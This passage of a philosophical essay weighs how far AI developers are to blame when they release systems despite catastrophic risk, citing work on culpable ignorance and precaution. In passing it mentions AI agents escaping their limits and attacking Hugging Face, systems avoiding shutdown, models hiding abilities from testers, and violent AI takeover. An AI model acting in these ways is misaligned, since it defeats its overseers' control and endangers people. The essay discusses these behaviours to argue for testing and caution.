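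Guerrero also discusses people who, like A, have never considered the question. Brandon is inviting his neighbours to a block party, and he can reasonably never wonder whether anyone lives in the abandoned house. Jill plans to demolish the house, so it would be unreasonable for her not to wonder, because a person inside would make the demolition wrong. Guerrero calls a state of affairs that would make an act impermissible a *blocker*, and thinks people should generally check for the obvious ones. A substantial chance of mass death is surely a blocker for releasing an AI system, but whether it is an obvious one depends on the period. A programmer in the 1990s could reasonably have missed it, but a developer can hardly do so now that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI discuss the danger in public.

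Guerrero gives no formula for how much inquiry is enough. Decision theory offers a rough one, which is that another round of inquiry is worthwhile if its chance of preventing a disaster, multiplied by the size of the disaster, is greater than the harm done by the delay. If a month of testing had a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a million deaths, it would save 100 lives on average. That would justify the month unless the delay did comparable harm, for instance by holding up a medical advance.

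A developer deciding whether testing is worthwhile has to use a probability of catastrophe that allows for the possibility that she is wrong. If she sets it at zero because she sincerely disbelieves in the risk, testing will seem worthless, and she will never check whether her confidence is justified. Jill, likewise, can't skip searching the house just because she is sure it is empty. People who feel certain about new technologies are wrong fairly often.

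### What inquiry a developer owes

These arguments imply a fairly definite set of tasks for a developer who thinks there is no danger:

1. She should state the strongest argument for the danger in terms that its holders would accept. Potter went wrong by putting a label on his critics' views and dismissing them. A developer who says that worried people have watched too many films about killer robots has not shown that she knows what they think. She could write their argument down and ask one of them whether she has got it right.

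2. She should take her objections to competent critics and let them answer. Clifford warned that someone who already holds a strong belief, or even wants to hold it, can't investigate it as fairly as someone in real doubt. So she shouldn't do this alone or only with colleagues who agree with her. The critics need to know the subject, and it helps if their salaries don't depend on her.

3. She should work out which claims her confidence rests on, and test them. The shipowner relied on the ship's past voyages, which were some evidence, but he could also have sent someone to look at the hull. A developer may be confident because she thinks that staff could always shut the system down. She can have people set up situations in which the system would do better at its task by avoiding a shutdown, and see what it does.

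4. She should say in advance what would change her mind. If she waits until a worrying result comes in, she may find it easy to explain away. If she can't think of any result that would move her, her tests are not really tests of her belief.

5. She should reopen the question when the evidence changes. A finding about one system may not hold for a more capable successor. And anyone whose confidence depended on AI agents staying within their limits had reason to think again after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

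B, as first described, completed the first two tasks by studying the best arguments and discussing them with critics who would challenge him. If he never tested the claims he relied on, or ignored new evidence in the year before the release, his excuse is weaker than it first appeared.

### Professional codes and the cost of error

Some of this care is already part of professional codes. Under the 2018 code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, members should evaluate systems thoroughly and take extraordinary care to identify the risks of machine learning systems. If they can't reliably predict a system's future risks, they should keep reassessing it as it evolves in use, or not deploy it. A member who feels sure that there is no risk still has this duty if she can't reliably predict the system's risks.

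The code of the IEEE, an association of engineers, is less demanding on this point. Its members promise to put public safety first, to promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public, and to seek honest criticism of their technical work. The promise to seek criticism matches the second task on the list. But a sincere disbeliever could keep the disclosure promise by saying nothing, since she knows of no danger to disclose. Neither code requires a member to state her opponents' case fairly or to say in advance what would change her mind.

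In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), the philosopher Heather Douglas argues that scientists have the same duty as everyone else not to be reckless or negligent, and must therefore consider what would happen to other people if their claims turned out to be false. The worse the consequences of a mistake, the more evidence they should require. Guerrero's duty applies when a person is about to act on a belief, while Douglas's also applies when a person asserts it to others who may rely on it. A developer should therefore examine the evidence carefully before telling legislators that there is no danger.

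On Douglas's view, a scientist may demand stronger proof that a drug is safe because deaths would be terrible, but she may not conclude for that reason that the drug is dangerous. Likewise, a developer must want better evidence for "this can't kill anyone" than for "this is 5 per cent faster", but she doesn't have to believe in a catastrophe just because it would be awful. She should also consider the opposite mistake of holding back a safe system that would have done a lot of good.

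### Chief executives and junior engineers

FitzPatrick's test depends on a person's abilities and opportunities, and Guerrero's depends on what she is going to do. Both therefore require much more of a chief executive than of a junior engineer. The chief executive can commission studies, see every test result and postpone the release. The junior engineer can do none of this, though she may have some say over the part of the system she works on.

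A demolition machine operator doesn't have to search the house himself if his foreman tells him that someone has. But if he sees a light in an upstairs window, he has to stop and tell somebody. Likewise, a junior engineer can usually rely on the colleagues responsible for looking for dangers, as long as she has some reason to think they are doing so. She still ought to understand the basic worry about catastrophic risk, consider how her own work could contribute to that risk, and report anything alarming. If she learns that the company has disbanded its safety team, she can no longer assume that someone else is looking for dangers.

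The chief executive can delegate the research, but she must make sure it is honest and competent. Her company may also have statutory duties to assess risks. FitzPatrick imagines Potter spending all his time smoking cigars at a club for ruthless capitalists, which would make it harder for him to discover his mistakes. FitzPatrick doesn't accept this as an excuse, because Potter chose his companions. The same is true of a chief executive who hires only people as confident as she is.

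### When inquiry may stop

Inquiry has to stop at some point, or nobody could ever release anything. Guerrero's president stops when she runs out of time to decide whether to sign the law. A developer's own company often sets her deadline, and she can't plead lack of time if she could have moved it. She may say that a rival would release something more dangerous if she waited. That might justify the release, but it would not make her belief better founded.

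A developer can reasonably stop checking when competent critics can no longer suggest a check that might change her decision and would be worth the delay, even if they still disagree with her. FitzPatrick accepts that some facts are so hard to establish that careful, open-minded people reach different conclusions, and he thinks those who get them wrong may be blameless. He admits that he has no general rule for distinguishing these cases from ones in which the person should have known better.

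## The view that lack of concern, not ignorance, decides blame

FitzPatrick's test depends on how a person came to be ignorant. Other philosophers think her *quality of will* matters more, meaning the attitude her conduct shows toward the people it affects. On their view, she deserves blame for a wrong act if it shows too little concern for others. The best-known defenders of this view are Nomy Arpaly, Elizabeth Harman and Matthew Talbert.

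On this view, it matters a great deal what a developer is mistaken about. A developer who wrongly thinks her system can't hurt anyone may care about people's lives as much as anybody does, but one who knows it might kill people and thinks this is no reason to wait probably doesn't care enough.

### What a person has to care about

Arpaly's main example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery even though he believes this is stealing from Jim's owner. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arpaly praises Huck because he responds to Jim's humanity, although he couldn't have explained this himself. Zimmerman thinks Huck deserves blame because he did what he believed was wrong.

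Arpaly thinks blame depends on whether a person cares about the things that really matter, such as whether people suffer or die, and that wanting to do the right thing is not enough to avoid it. Alvarez and Littlejohn agree in *When Ignorance is No Excuse* that merely wanting to be moral shouldn't excuse a person who is unmoved by the things that make acts wrong.

People who make factual mistakes often still have this concern. *Ethics is Hard! What Follows?* (Harman 2019) describes a woman who gives her sick husband poison, with every reason to believe it is the cure. She is blameless if she took proper care over her evidence. Carla, by contrast, spoons a powder into Daniel's coffee while thinking it equally likely to be sugar or poison. Not knowing which it is doesn't excuse her, because she knows she is taking a 50 per cent chance of poisoning him.

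### The dispute over moral ignorance

Alvarez and Littlejohn dispute Rosen's Parity Thesis and his claim that it is unfair to blame people for acting on blameless moral beliefs. They argue that blameless factual ignorance excuses in a way that moral ignorance does not, a view they call the Asymmetry Thesis.

Harman argues that cases like the poisoned husband don't support Rosen's conclusion. One could explain the wife's innocence by saying that she didn't know she was poisoning him or that she didn't know she was doing wrong. The first explanation is enough, so the case doesn't support the idea that not knowing an act is wrong would excuse someone who knew all the facts. This removes one reason to believe Rosen, but it doesn't show that he is mistaken.

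Alvarez and Littlejohn answer the point about fairness by comparing morality with law. Not counting ignorance of the law as a full excuse gives people more reason to find out what the law requires, and the rule is not obviously unfair. They see nothing inherently unfair in treating moral ignorance the same way. The comparison is limited, because a state can have reasons to punish people who don't deserve it.

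Harman argues that a sincere moral belief can even make a wrong worse. In one example, Kurt and Louis both campaign successfully against same-sex marriage, which stops Mark from marrying his partner. Kurt has no false beliefs about the facts but sincerely thinks same-sex relationships are worth less. Louis disagrees with the campaign and works for it only because it pays well. Harman thinks Mark can reasonably resent Kurt more, because Kurt holds a demeaning view of his relationship as well as taking away his rights. Some readers will find Louis worse, since he worked for money against people he knew were right. But the example makes it hard to assume that Kurt's sincerity excuses him.

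Levy and FitzPatrick would object that people deserve blame only if we could reasonably have expected them to do better. In *It's a Wonderful Life*, Mr Potter keeps $8,000 that George Bailey's uncle has mislaid, hoping to ruin George. Talbert agrees with Levy that we can't reasonably expect Potter to correct his moral views, but blames him anyway. Talbert thinks George can fairly resent Potter for harming him deliberately and treating his welfare as unimportant, whether or not Potter could have reasoned his way to a better view.

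The two sides disagree partly because they mean different things by blame. Talbert mostly means resentment, while his critics mean what a wrongdoer deserves to suffer. Mason (2015) distinguishes ordinary blameworthiness, which requires moral knowledge, from what she calls objective blameworthiness, which applies to morally ignorant people whose ignorance shows bad will. An unfortunate upbringing can undermine objective blameworthiness. If Mason is roughly right, survivors could reasonably resent a morally ignorant developer even if she deserved less suffering than someone who knew she was doing wrong.

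### Sorting developers' claims

"These systems cannot escape control" is a factual claim, and tests of AI systems can provide evidence for or against it. LeCun's denial that a superhuman AI could suddenly take over and Huang's estimate of zero for 2030 are also factual claims. Either man could be wrong and still care about people as much as his critics do.

"A 1 per cent chance is worth the benefits" and "future people do not count" are moral claims. People could agree on every fact about an AI system and still disagree about them. Alexandr Wang's rejection of a "handover" to AI is also a moral claim.

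Some people in the field are much less worried about a handover. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on machines that learn by trial and error, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for AI to succeed humanity and should not fear it. He also called this succession inevitable, which is a factual claim. The view that AI successors would be a worthy replacement for humanity is a moral one, but it may depend on factual beliefs, such as that the successors would be conscious and have good lives. *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (Harman 2011) makes an exception for false moral beliefs that rest on a blameless factual mistake. A developer who welcomed AI successors only because she wrongly thought they would be happy might therefore have an excuse that Kurt lacks.

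Many dismissals of the danger are partly factual and partly moral. Suppose that two developers both put the chance of their system killing everyone at 1 in 10,000. With about 8 billion people alive, that is 800,000 deaths on average. One developer calls the risk negligible and releases the system, while the other refuses to. Since their estimates are the same, their disagreement is about how much risk they may impose on other people. Calling the risk "negligible" both estimates it and judges it acceptable. LeCun's remark that he was not worried "at all" is ambiguous in the same way, since a person may be unworried because she thinks something won't happen or because she wouldn't much mind if it did.

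One way to tell lack of concern from ignorance is to ask the developer what she would do if she thought catastrophe was more likely. Suppose she puts the chance at 0.1 per cent and intends to release. If she says she would stop at 1 per cent, her decision depends on her estimate, and she disagrees about the facts with anyone who thinks the chance is 5 per cent. If she would go ahead even at 10 per cent, her disagreement with that person is moral, and better evidence about the system wouldn't resolve it. The probability at which she would stop shows how much risk she finds acceptable.

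Asking a developer whether she would release a system if the risk of catastrophe were one in a hundred resembles Guerrero's test of whether someone acted from ignorance, but it also works when she gives no number and says only that "the risk is negligible".

If she says she would release at 10 per cent because a competitor would release if she didn't, she is relying on another factual belief, and the questioner should ask what she would do if the competitor agreed to wait. People also find it easy to be cautious about hypothetical numbers, so the questioner should look at what she did the last time her own estimate went up. If it rose from 1 to 5 per cent and nothing about her work changed, that is some evidence that she would accept a 5 per cent risk.

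### Developers B and E

On this view, B has a good excuse, because he studied the arguments for the danger before wrongly rejecting them. He took his objections to people who would challenge them, as you would expect of someone who cared whether his system killed anyone. Misreading clear evidence doesn't by itself show a lack of concern, though Sher or Clarke might blame him for it.

B still has to answer the question about higher probabilities. If he put the chance at zero, or would have stopped had he thought it was 1 per cent, his mistake was factual. But if his research led him to estimate 2 per cent and he decided the danger wasn't worth bothering with, his excuse would be much weaker, because he would have knowingly exposed everyone to that chance, as Carla did with Daniel.

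E is much harder to excuse. She agrees with the people worried about AI risk about the facts, so she can't say she didn't know people might die. If her moral view is false, releasing the AI shows that she gave their lives too little weight, even if she held that view sincerely.

Thinking long and hard about ethics would not excuse E either. Harman criticises FitzPatrick for assuming that Potter could only have gone wrong by thinking badly. She describes a ruthless businessman whose brother objects to his methods. He takes the objection seriously, discusses it at length with his brother and others, and concludes that maximising profit is best for the economy overall. Harman thinks he has done everything he should to manage his beliefs but is still to blame for what he does to people. E could likewise carry out every task on the list for a disbelieving developer and be no less to blame, because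 those tasks are for finding out whether the system is dangerous, and she already thinks it is.

Harman admits that luck can affect how much blame a person deserves. Someone who grew up among people with terrible values may have bad values through no fault of her own. Harman compares her to a drunk driver who happens to hit a child, and is more to blame than an equally drunk driver who gets home without incident. Anyone who thinks the two drivers are equally blameworthy will probably find Harman's view of E too harsh.

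### Developer A

A never thought about catastrophic risk, so she never judged whether it was acceptable. Talbert and Harman usually treat factual ignorance as an excuse, but it can also be a sign of not caring. *Ethics of ignorance* (Wieland 2020) describes attributionism, the view that people are culpable for their ignorance whenever it is due to a lack of moral concern.

The philosopher Angela Smith argues that people tend to notice things that affect what they value. If a man never notices that his music is keeping the neighbours awake, his failure is involuntary, but it may still show that he doesn't think their sleep important.

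Talbert mostly agrees with Smith but warns against concluding too quickly that someone cared too little. Some parents have forgotten a child in a hot car, with terrible results, and their accounts make it hard to believe they loved the child too little. He thinks we should be especially cautious when someone didn't realise what her act would lead to.

Suppose A had spent weeks working out how her system might embarrass the company, lose customers or break a contract, but never thought to ask whether it might kill anyone. She could clearly think about things going wrong, and she did so when the company would suffer, which is fairly good evidence of indifference. If she had never thought about failures of any kind, she may just be unimaginative. And if she was working in the 1990s, when hardly any of her colleagues discussed the danger, her failure to think of it is very little evidence of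 how much she cared.

People may be to blame even without being indifferent if the warning signs are obvious. Harman imagines a man who strikes a match to find his way when the lights go out in a building that smells of gas. It doesn't occur to him that this might cause an explosion. Harman thinks he may still be to blame, since he was capable of realising it. In *When is Failure to Realize Something Exculpatory?* (2017), she accepts that failing to realise something does sometimes excuse a person. A developer who had read about AI agents breaking out of their limits, and never wondered what her own agents might do, would be rather like the man with the match.

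### People who care deeply and get it wrong

The case against E assumes that if her moral beliefs are false, she must care too little. Miller argues in *Can Morally Ignorant Agents Care Enough?* that this doesn't follow. In Miller's example, Clark works at a bottling plant, where a machine breaks down through no fault of his. Nobody will find out unless he reports it, and if he does, his manager will probably cut his overtime, which he needs to pay for his children's toothache treatment. Clark thinks that one must always be honest, whatever the consequences. He agonises over it, tells the manager, and loses the money.

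Miller supposes that Clark should have kept quiet. He then imagines Mark, who is in a similar situation and loves his children exactly as much as Clark loves his, but who says nothing because he is less strict about honesty. If Mark cares enough about his children, so does Clark. Clark's mistake is caring too much about telling the truth. So moral ignorance can sometimes excuse even if blame depends entirely on concern for others. Hartford goes further and argues that, on quality-of-will accounts, moral and factual ignorance excuse in the same way.

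This excuse needs limits, or a slaveholder could claim that she cares a great deal about her slaves and merely cares too much about her income. Miller tentatively suggests that the excuse should apply only if the person was weighing genuine moral considerations against each other and neither was vastly more important than the other.

Some developers who accept a 1 per cent risk would meet these conditions. A 1 per cent chance of killing everyone alive means about 80 million expected deaths. Suppose a developer had good reason to think that releasing her system now instead of a year later would save 50 million lives through better medicine. If we count only people now alive, she would be making a mistake, but she would be weighing lives against lives, and the numbers would be fairly close. She would have no such excuse if she accepted the same risk to get a product out before a competitor's.

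Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. Many thoughtful people think this would be an enormous loss. Others think that nobody is wronged by never being born, though they usually agree that we should avoid harming people who will exist. Miller's account treats giving something too little weight differently from giving it none. Utilitarians think that promises matter only for their effects on happiness. If promises matter in themselves, Miller thinks that a utilitarian's theory reflects a lack of concern for them, even if the utilitarian feels strongly about keeping them. By the same reasoning, a developer who says that future people don't count at all shows a lack of concern for them if she is wrong, even if she likes the idea of having grandchildren.

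It seems harsh to blame a developer very much for a mistaken view about what we owe future generations when she may have got it from a serious philosophical argument. Talbert allows for degrees of blame. Admirers of Robert E. Lee say that he fought for the Confederacy out of loyalty to Virginia. Talbert thinks Lee was wrong to fight, but points out that people would be much less willing to excuse him if his only motives had been racial hatred and a wish to preserve slavery. His critics value loyalty too. Likewise, a developer who has thought carefully about future generations and reached the wrong answer deserves less blame than one who simply doesn't care about them. But her view about future people wouldn't excuse her for risking the lives of the 8 billion people alive now.

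Developers who welcome AI successors may also be moved by something that matters, since the welfare of conscious machines would be important if such machines existed. If a developer hoped that people would gradually and willingly hand over to AI, and never expected anyone to die, her failure to foresee a violent takeover would be a factual mistake. But if she foresaw that the succession might be violent and thought the result would be worth it, she decided that the future she preferred mattered more than other people's lives and their objections to losing them. It is hard to see how she could have decided this while caring enough about those people.

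## The view that a small remaining doubt already demands precaution

On this view, a developer who cares a great deal about other people's lives and sincerely believes that her system won't kill anyone must still take precautions before releasing it if she isn't certain. People often have good reason to guard against things they don't expect to happen. A homeowner who believes that her house won't burn down this year still buys a smoke alarm. If the developer ignores her remaining doubt, she can be to blame for the result, however carefully she looked into the danger.

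### Don't Know, Don't Kill

Guerrero describes a man called Douglas who is thinking of killing a healthy pig for dinner. Douglas wonders whether pigs matter so much morally that killing one for food would be wrong. He tries hard to answer the question but can't. He would spare the pig if he knew it mattered that much, and he has plenty of other food he would enjoy. But he likes the taste of pork, so he kills the pig and eats it. Guerrero supposes, for the sake of the example, that this was wrong.

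Guerrero offers Douglas as a counterexample to the first step of the regress argument, which holds that a person who acts from ignorance deserves blame only if she is to blame for being ignorant. The question was hard and Douglas made a reasonable effort to answer it, so he is not to blame for his ignorance. Guerrero thinks he is still to blame for killing the pig, because he knew he might be doing something seriously wrong and had no important reason to take the chance. Douglas is ignorant of a moral fact, but Guerrero says similar examples work for non-moral facts.

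Douglas breaks a principle that Guerrero calls "Don't Know, Don't Kill". If a person knows that she does not know whether a living organism has significant moral status, she is blameworthy for killing it or having it killed, unless she believes that something of substantial moral significance compels her to. Guerrero thinks she is blameworthy even if the organism turns out to lack that status, just as a driver who speeds through a red light is reckless even when the junction is empty.

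Developers know that people have moral status, so their doubts are about what their systems will do. A variant that Guerrero calls "Don't Know, Don't Shoot" fits their case better. It applies to someone who fires a gun into a place without knowing whether anyone is there. Similarly, a developer who knows that she doesn't know whether her system will cause mass death would be to blame for releasing it, unless she believed that something morally important compelled her to. Saving a great many lives might count as important enough, but keeping a promise to investors wouldn't.

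The principle seems too strict as it stands, since no driver knows for certain that she won't kill a pedestrian today. Guerrero considers limiting it to people who are less than, say, 80 per cent confident, and remarks that anyone who is only 80 per cent sure of not hitting someone shouldn't be driving. A driver who is only 99 per cent sure shouldn't be driving either, because she would expect to hit someone about once in every hundred trips. Developer D is 99 per cent sure that there will be no catastrophe, so the 80 per cent threshold would let him release his system. That threshold is far too low when billions of lives are at stake, even if it may be about right for a pig.

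In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) proposes that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He uses the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, roughly one per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. D's estimate is 100,000 times higher than this bound.

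### Häggström's taxi driver

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines sitting in a taxi with two close relatives when the bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of a crash that kills all four of them. Häggström says that any sane passenger would refuse.

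In his August 2025 essay, Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, whose company was then about to release GPT-5. Nobody has a reliable figure for the risk from a new AI model, and far more is at stake than in the taxi. The driver at least asks his passengers, whereas Altman had asked few or none of the 8 billion people whose lives he might be risking. Häggström thinks each of these differences gives Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has.

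He may be wrong about the stakes. An advanced AI might cure diseases, while the jump saves only five minutes. If the possible benefits grow along with the possible harm, higher stakes don't by themselves count against taking the risk.

The point about consent is stronger, and it applies even to a developer who sees no danger. If the driver sincerely believed he was certain to reach the other side, his passengers would still want a say, because they might not share his confidence. Häggström accepts that no large project could go ahead if everyone it affected had a veto. He instead asks for democratic consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters know enough to judge it.

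Häggström puts the current risk well into double-digit percentages. He grants that others will dispute this, but says developers should have to show before release that the risk is small. Price agrees that the burden of proof should fall more heavily on one side, as in a criminal trial, where the prosecution has to prove its case because convicting an innocent person is so bad.

D's credence equals the chance that the taxi crashes, and most people would blame the driver if he jumped without asking his passengers and they died.

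### The chance that a safety argument is wrong

Developer B may put the risk at one in a million, or even at zero. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why he shouldn't simply act on such a figure. When an expert calculates that a disaster is very unlikely, the result assumes that the calculation and everything behind it are right. There is always some chance of a mistake, and the danger may be much greater if there is one. If f is the chance that the argument for safety is flawed, s is the risk if it is sound and d is the risk if it is flawed, then

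$$\text{total risk} = s(1 - f) + df$$

The overall risk is the risk if the argument is sound times the chance that it is sound, plus the risk if the argument is flawed times the chance that it is flawed.

Suppose that B's argument, if sound, puts the risk at one in a million. He thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that it has a serious flaw, and a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe if it does. These figures are only assumptions, but they give

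$$0.000001 \times 0.95 + 0.02 \times 0.05 = 0.00000095 + 0.001 \approx 0.001$$

The total is about 0.1 per cent, a thousand times the figure from B's argument. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, that is about 8 million expected deaths. The table shows how the result changes with his assumptions.

| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance of a flaw | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk | Expected deaths |
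|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 5% | 2% | 0.1% | 8 million |
| zero | 5% | 2% | 0.1% | 8 million |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 2% | 0.02% | 1.6 million |
| 1 in a million | 5% | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.8 million |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 0.2% | 0.002% | 0.17 million |

Setting the risk to zero in the case where the argument is sound removes only about 7,600 of the 8 million expected deaths. The rest come from the chance that B is wrong multiplied by the danger if he is. So even if B concludes that a catastrophe is impossible, he still has to ask how likely he is to have made a mistake.

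Experts sometimes give probabilities of catastrophe far below any plausible rate of error in their own analysis. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. Mangano had co-written a study of whether black holes from the Large Hadron Collider could destroy the Earth. The chance of an error in a long physics paper is vastly greater than 10⁻⁴⁰.

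Ord and colleagues use retractions to estimate how common serious flaws are in scientific papers. They cite a statistical model's estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The true rate of serious flaws is probably higher, since journals don't retract every flawed paper. Arguments about future AI may well be wrong more often than published science, because people have had less chance to test them.

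It is much harder to say how dangerous things would be if the argument were flawed, because a bad argument for safety isn't evidence of danger. An earlier accelerator, at Brookhaven in the United States, ran for five years on the basis of a flawed safety report. The report's argument was that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time without destroying the Earth or the Moon, but it didn't account for the fact that nobody would be around to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. When Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected for this in 2005, they still estimated the risk at below one in a trillion per year. By contrast, the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons but left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The yield was 15 megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

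B can lower his total of expected deaths by finding a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If the two were independent and each had a 5 per cent chance of a flaw, the chance that both were flawed would be 0.25 per cent, and the 8 million expected deaths would fall to about 400,000. Mangano's study did something like this with three arguments, each a backup in case the one before it failed. But two arguments for the safety of AI may share an assumption, for instance that people would notice trouble in time to stop it, and both could fail if that assumption is wrong.

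D may not need the formula. If his 1 per cent already allows for the chance that he is wrong, using the formula would count the same doubt twice.

### Tiny probabilities and huge stakes

The obvious objection is that this reasoning would require people to act on almost any doubt. Suppose a stranger says he will kill a trillion people by magic unless you give him your wallet. If you think there is a one-in-a-billion chance he is telling the truth, keeping your wallet leads to 1,000 expected deaths. Yet hardly anyone thinks you have to hand it over. Philosophers call this kind of case *Pascal's mugging*, after Blaise Pascal's argument that the infinite reward of heaven makes it rational to bet on God's existence.

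Häggström thinks a one in a million chance of killing everyone alive, which amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, deserves very serious weight. But he won't call such a risk forbidden on that basis alone. The expected deaths increase enormously if future people are included. Bostrom conservatively estimates that 10¹⁶ people could still live on this planet, so the same one in a million chance would amount to 10 billion expected deaths. With his larger estimates, which involve settling other galaxies, even a 10⁻³⁰ chance of extinction can mean trillions of expected deaths. Häggström suspects that anyone who crosses a street has a greater than 10⁻³⁰ chance of setting off a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War.

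Some theorists therefore ignore probabilities below a threshold, and the philosopher Bradley Monton defends a version of this. It deals with the stranger and his magic, but it doesn't help B much, because a 0.1 per cent chance is about the chance of tossing ten heads in a row, which is too likely to ignore. Bengio makes a similar reply in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, citing a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction-level harm, far above a Pascalian probability. B rejects that estimate, so the reply won't persuade him, but he still has to get below the threshold on his own figures. If his argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk were 1 in 10,000 if it was, his total risk would be around one in a million, nearly all of it from the risk that remains if the argument is sound. But it would take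 extraordinary confidence to think that only one in 10,000 such arguments about a new technology is wrong.

Risks that each fall below a threshold can also add up to a large one. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said in 2023 that he would accept up to a 2 per cent chance of extinction from continued AI development, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström points out that people shouldn't apply such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 per cent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. A developer who ignores every risk below some threshold therefore has to count the risks from later models and from other companies' models.

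Ord and colleagues answer the worry that their method would forbid everything. Nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. But since there is no plausible way for this to happen, holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two doubts cancel out. People have described ways in which an AI system could escape control and kill people, so the doubts about AI don't cancel so neatly. Aaronson hopes that AI will prevent other disasters. A developer has to weigh that possibility against the danger and can't just assume that the two balance.

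### Estimates that nobody can check

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the probability estimates themselves. They say that an insurer can estimate a driver's risk from past accidents, but nothing like extinction by AI has ever happened. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids using physics and the record of smaller impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and politics. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, and in one forecasting tournament their estimates differed by a factor of 100 or more.

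A good track record doesn't show whom to trust, either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who are identical except that one never gives any event less than a 1 per cent chance. She may greatly overestimate rare disasters, but under one standard scoring rule it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show that she was worse. This matters for D, whose "1 per cent" may be a careful estimate or just the lowest number that came to mind. The same doubt applies to the 5 per cent and 2 per cent in B's calculation. Narayanan and Kapoor add that no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong.

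But their argument is about public policy. They think governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial guesses, and they accept that forecasts may be useful to companies. A developer who delays her own release isn't forcing anything on her competitors. If she goes ahead, she exposes other people to whatever danger there is, and it seems fair to expect her to justify that to them.

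Unreliable estimates don't support confidence that there is no danger, either. Aryeh Englander, a reader commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, as the newsletter was then called, argued that if nobody can forecast the risk, nobody can be sure that restrictions are unnecessary. Bengio agrees that experts' guesses aren't enough to settle policy, but he thinks they carry some information. He also thinks people can reason about the danger without numbers, for example by asking what would happen if someone built a superintelligent AI and gave it dangerous goals.

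In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend precautions that would do good even if the risk were negligible. They favour reducing uncertainty and making society more resilient, and warn that drastic measures to keep superintelligent AI under control could make things much worse. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that it is a mistake to label some risks "speculative" and then give them low priority. This dispute matters less for light precautions, such as monitoring a system after release, than for burdensome ones.

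### The cost of delay

Precaution can also lead to deaths, because if an AI system would speed up medical research, some people will die during a delay who would otherwise have lived. Bengio answers that a breakthrough that doubled life expectancy wouldn't be worth much if it came with a risk of everyone dying, so it may be better to cure cancer a little later. This is convincing if the delay makes the system much safer. But a person who dies this year gains nothing from a cure next year, and if nobody learns anything about safety in that time, the delay causes her death without any benefit.

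So a developer has to judge a precaution, such as a further round of inquiry, by how much of the risk it would remove and how much harm it would do. Suppose a year's delay would cause 2 million deaths and remove a tenth of the risk. D's estimate of 1 per cent amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so the delay would prevent 8 million, far more than it would cause. B's estimate of 0.1 per cent amounts to 8 million, so the delay would prevent only 800,000, and B could reasonably refuse. The delay would prevent as many deaths as it caused if the risk were 0.25 per cent.

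This calculation counts only people alive today and assumes that nobody else releases something similar in the meantime. Including future generations would strengthen the case for delay, while a reckless competitor would weaken it.

### Which precautions D and B owe

The table extends the example to other precautions. The costs and the shares of risk removed are invented, but they show why a person can be obliged to take one precaution but not another.

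| Precaution | Assumed cost in lives | Share of risk removed | Deaths averted on D's estimate | Deaths averted on B's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A week of extra testing | 40,000 | 5% | 4 million | 400,000 |
| Monitoring after release, with the means to withdraw the system | close to none | 5% | 4 million | 400,000 |
| A year's delay | 2 million | 10% | 8 million | 800,000 |
| Not building the system | all the lives it would save | 100% | 80 million | 8 million |

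D owes the testing, the monitoring and the year's delay, but he can't treat a good test result as proof of safety. Häggström points out that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and that a clever enough model could hide its abilities from the testers. The testers also have to use the model before anyone knows whether it is safe.

If D still puts the risk near 1 per cent after all this, he should probably not release the system at all. He could defend going ahead if it would save more than 80 million lives that no safer system could save. At 2 million lives a year, that would take 40 years, and the people he put at risk could still complain that nobody had asked them. As first described, D knew about the risk but neither delayed nor tightened his controls, so on this view he is to blame.

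B must test and monitor the system but need not delay it. Whether he may build it depends on what it is for. If it would save 2 million lives a year, then after four years its benefits would outweigh the 8 million expected deaths implied by his estimate. If it would only make offices more efficient, it would be hard to justify even on that estimate. Many people will think this asks too much of someone who sincerely believes there is no danger, and B can reply that his doubt is smaller than the example assumes. But even a much smaller doubt would call for monitoring, which costs almost nothing.

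B did not tighten his controls either. On the other views, his careful study of the danger gives him a good excuse, unless he misread clear evidence. On this view the excuse is incomplete, because he could have added cheap controls and still released the system on time. If those controls would have prevented the catastrophe, he bears some of the blame for the deaths, though less than D. If they would have made no difference, he is to blame only for not using them.

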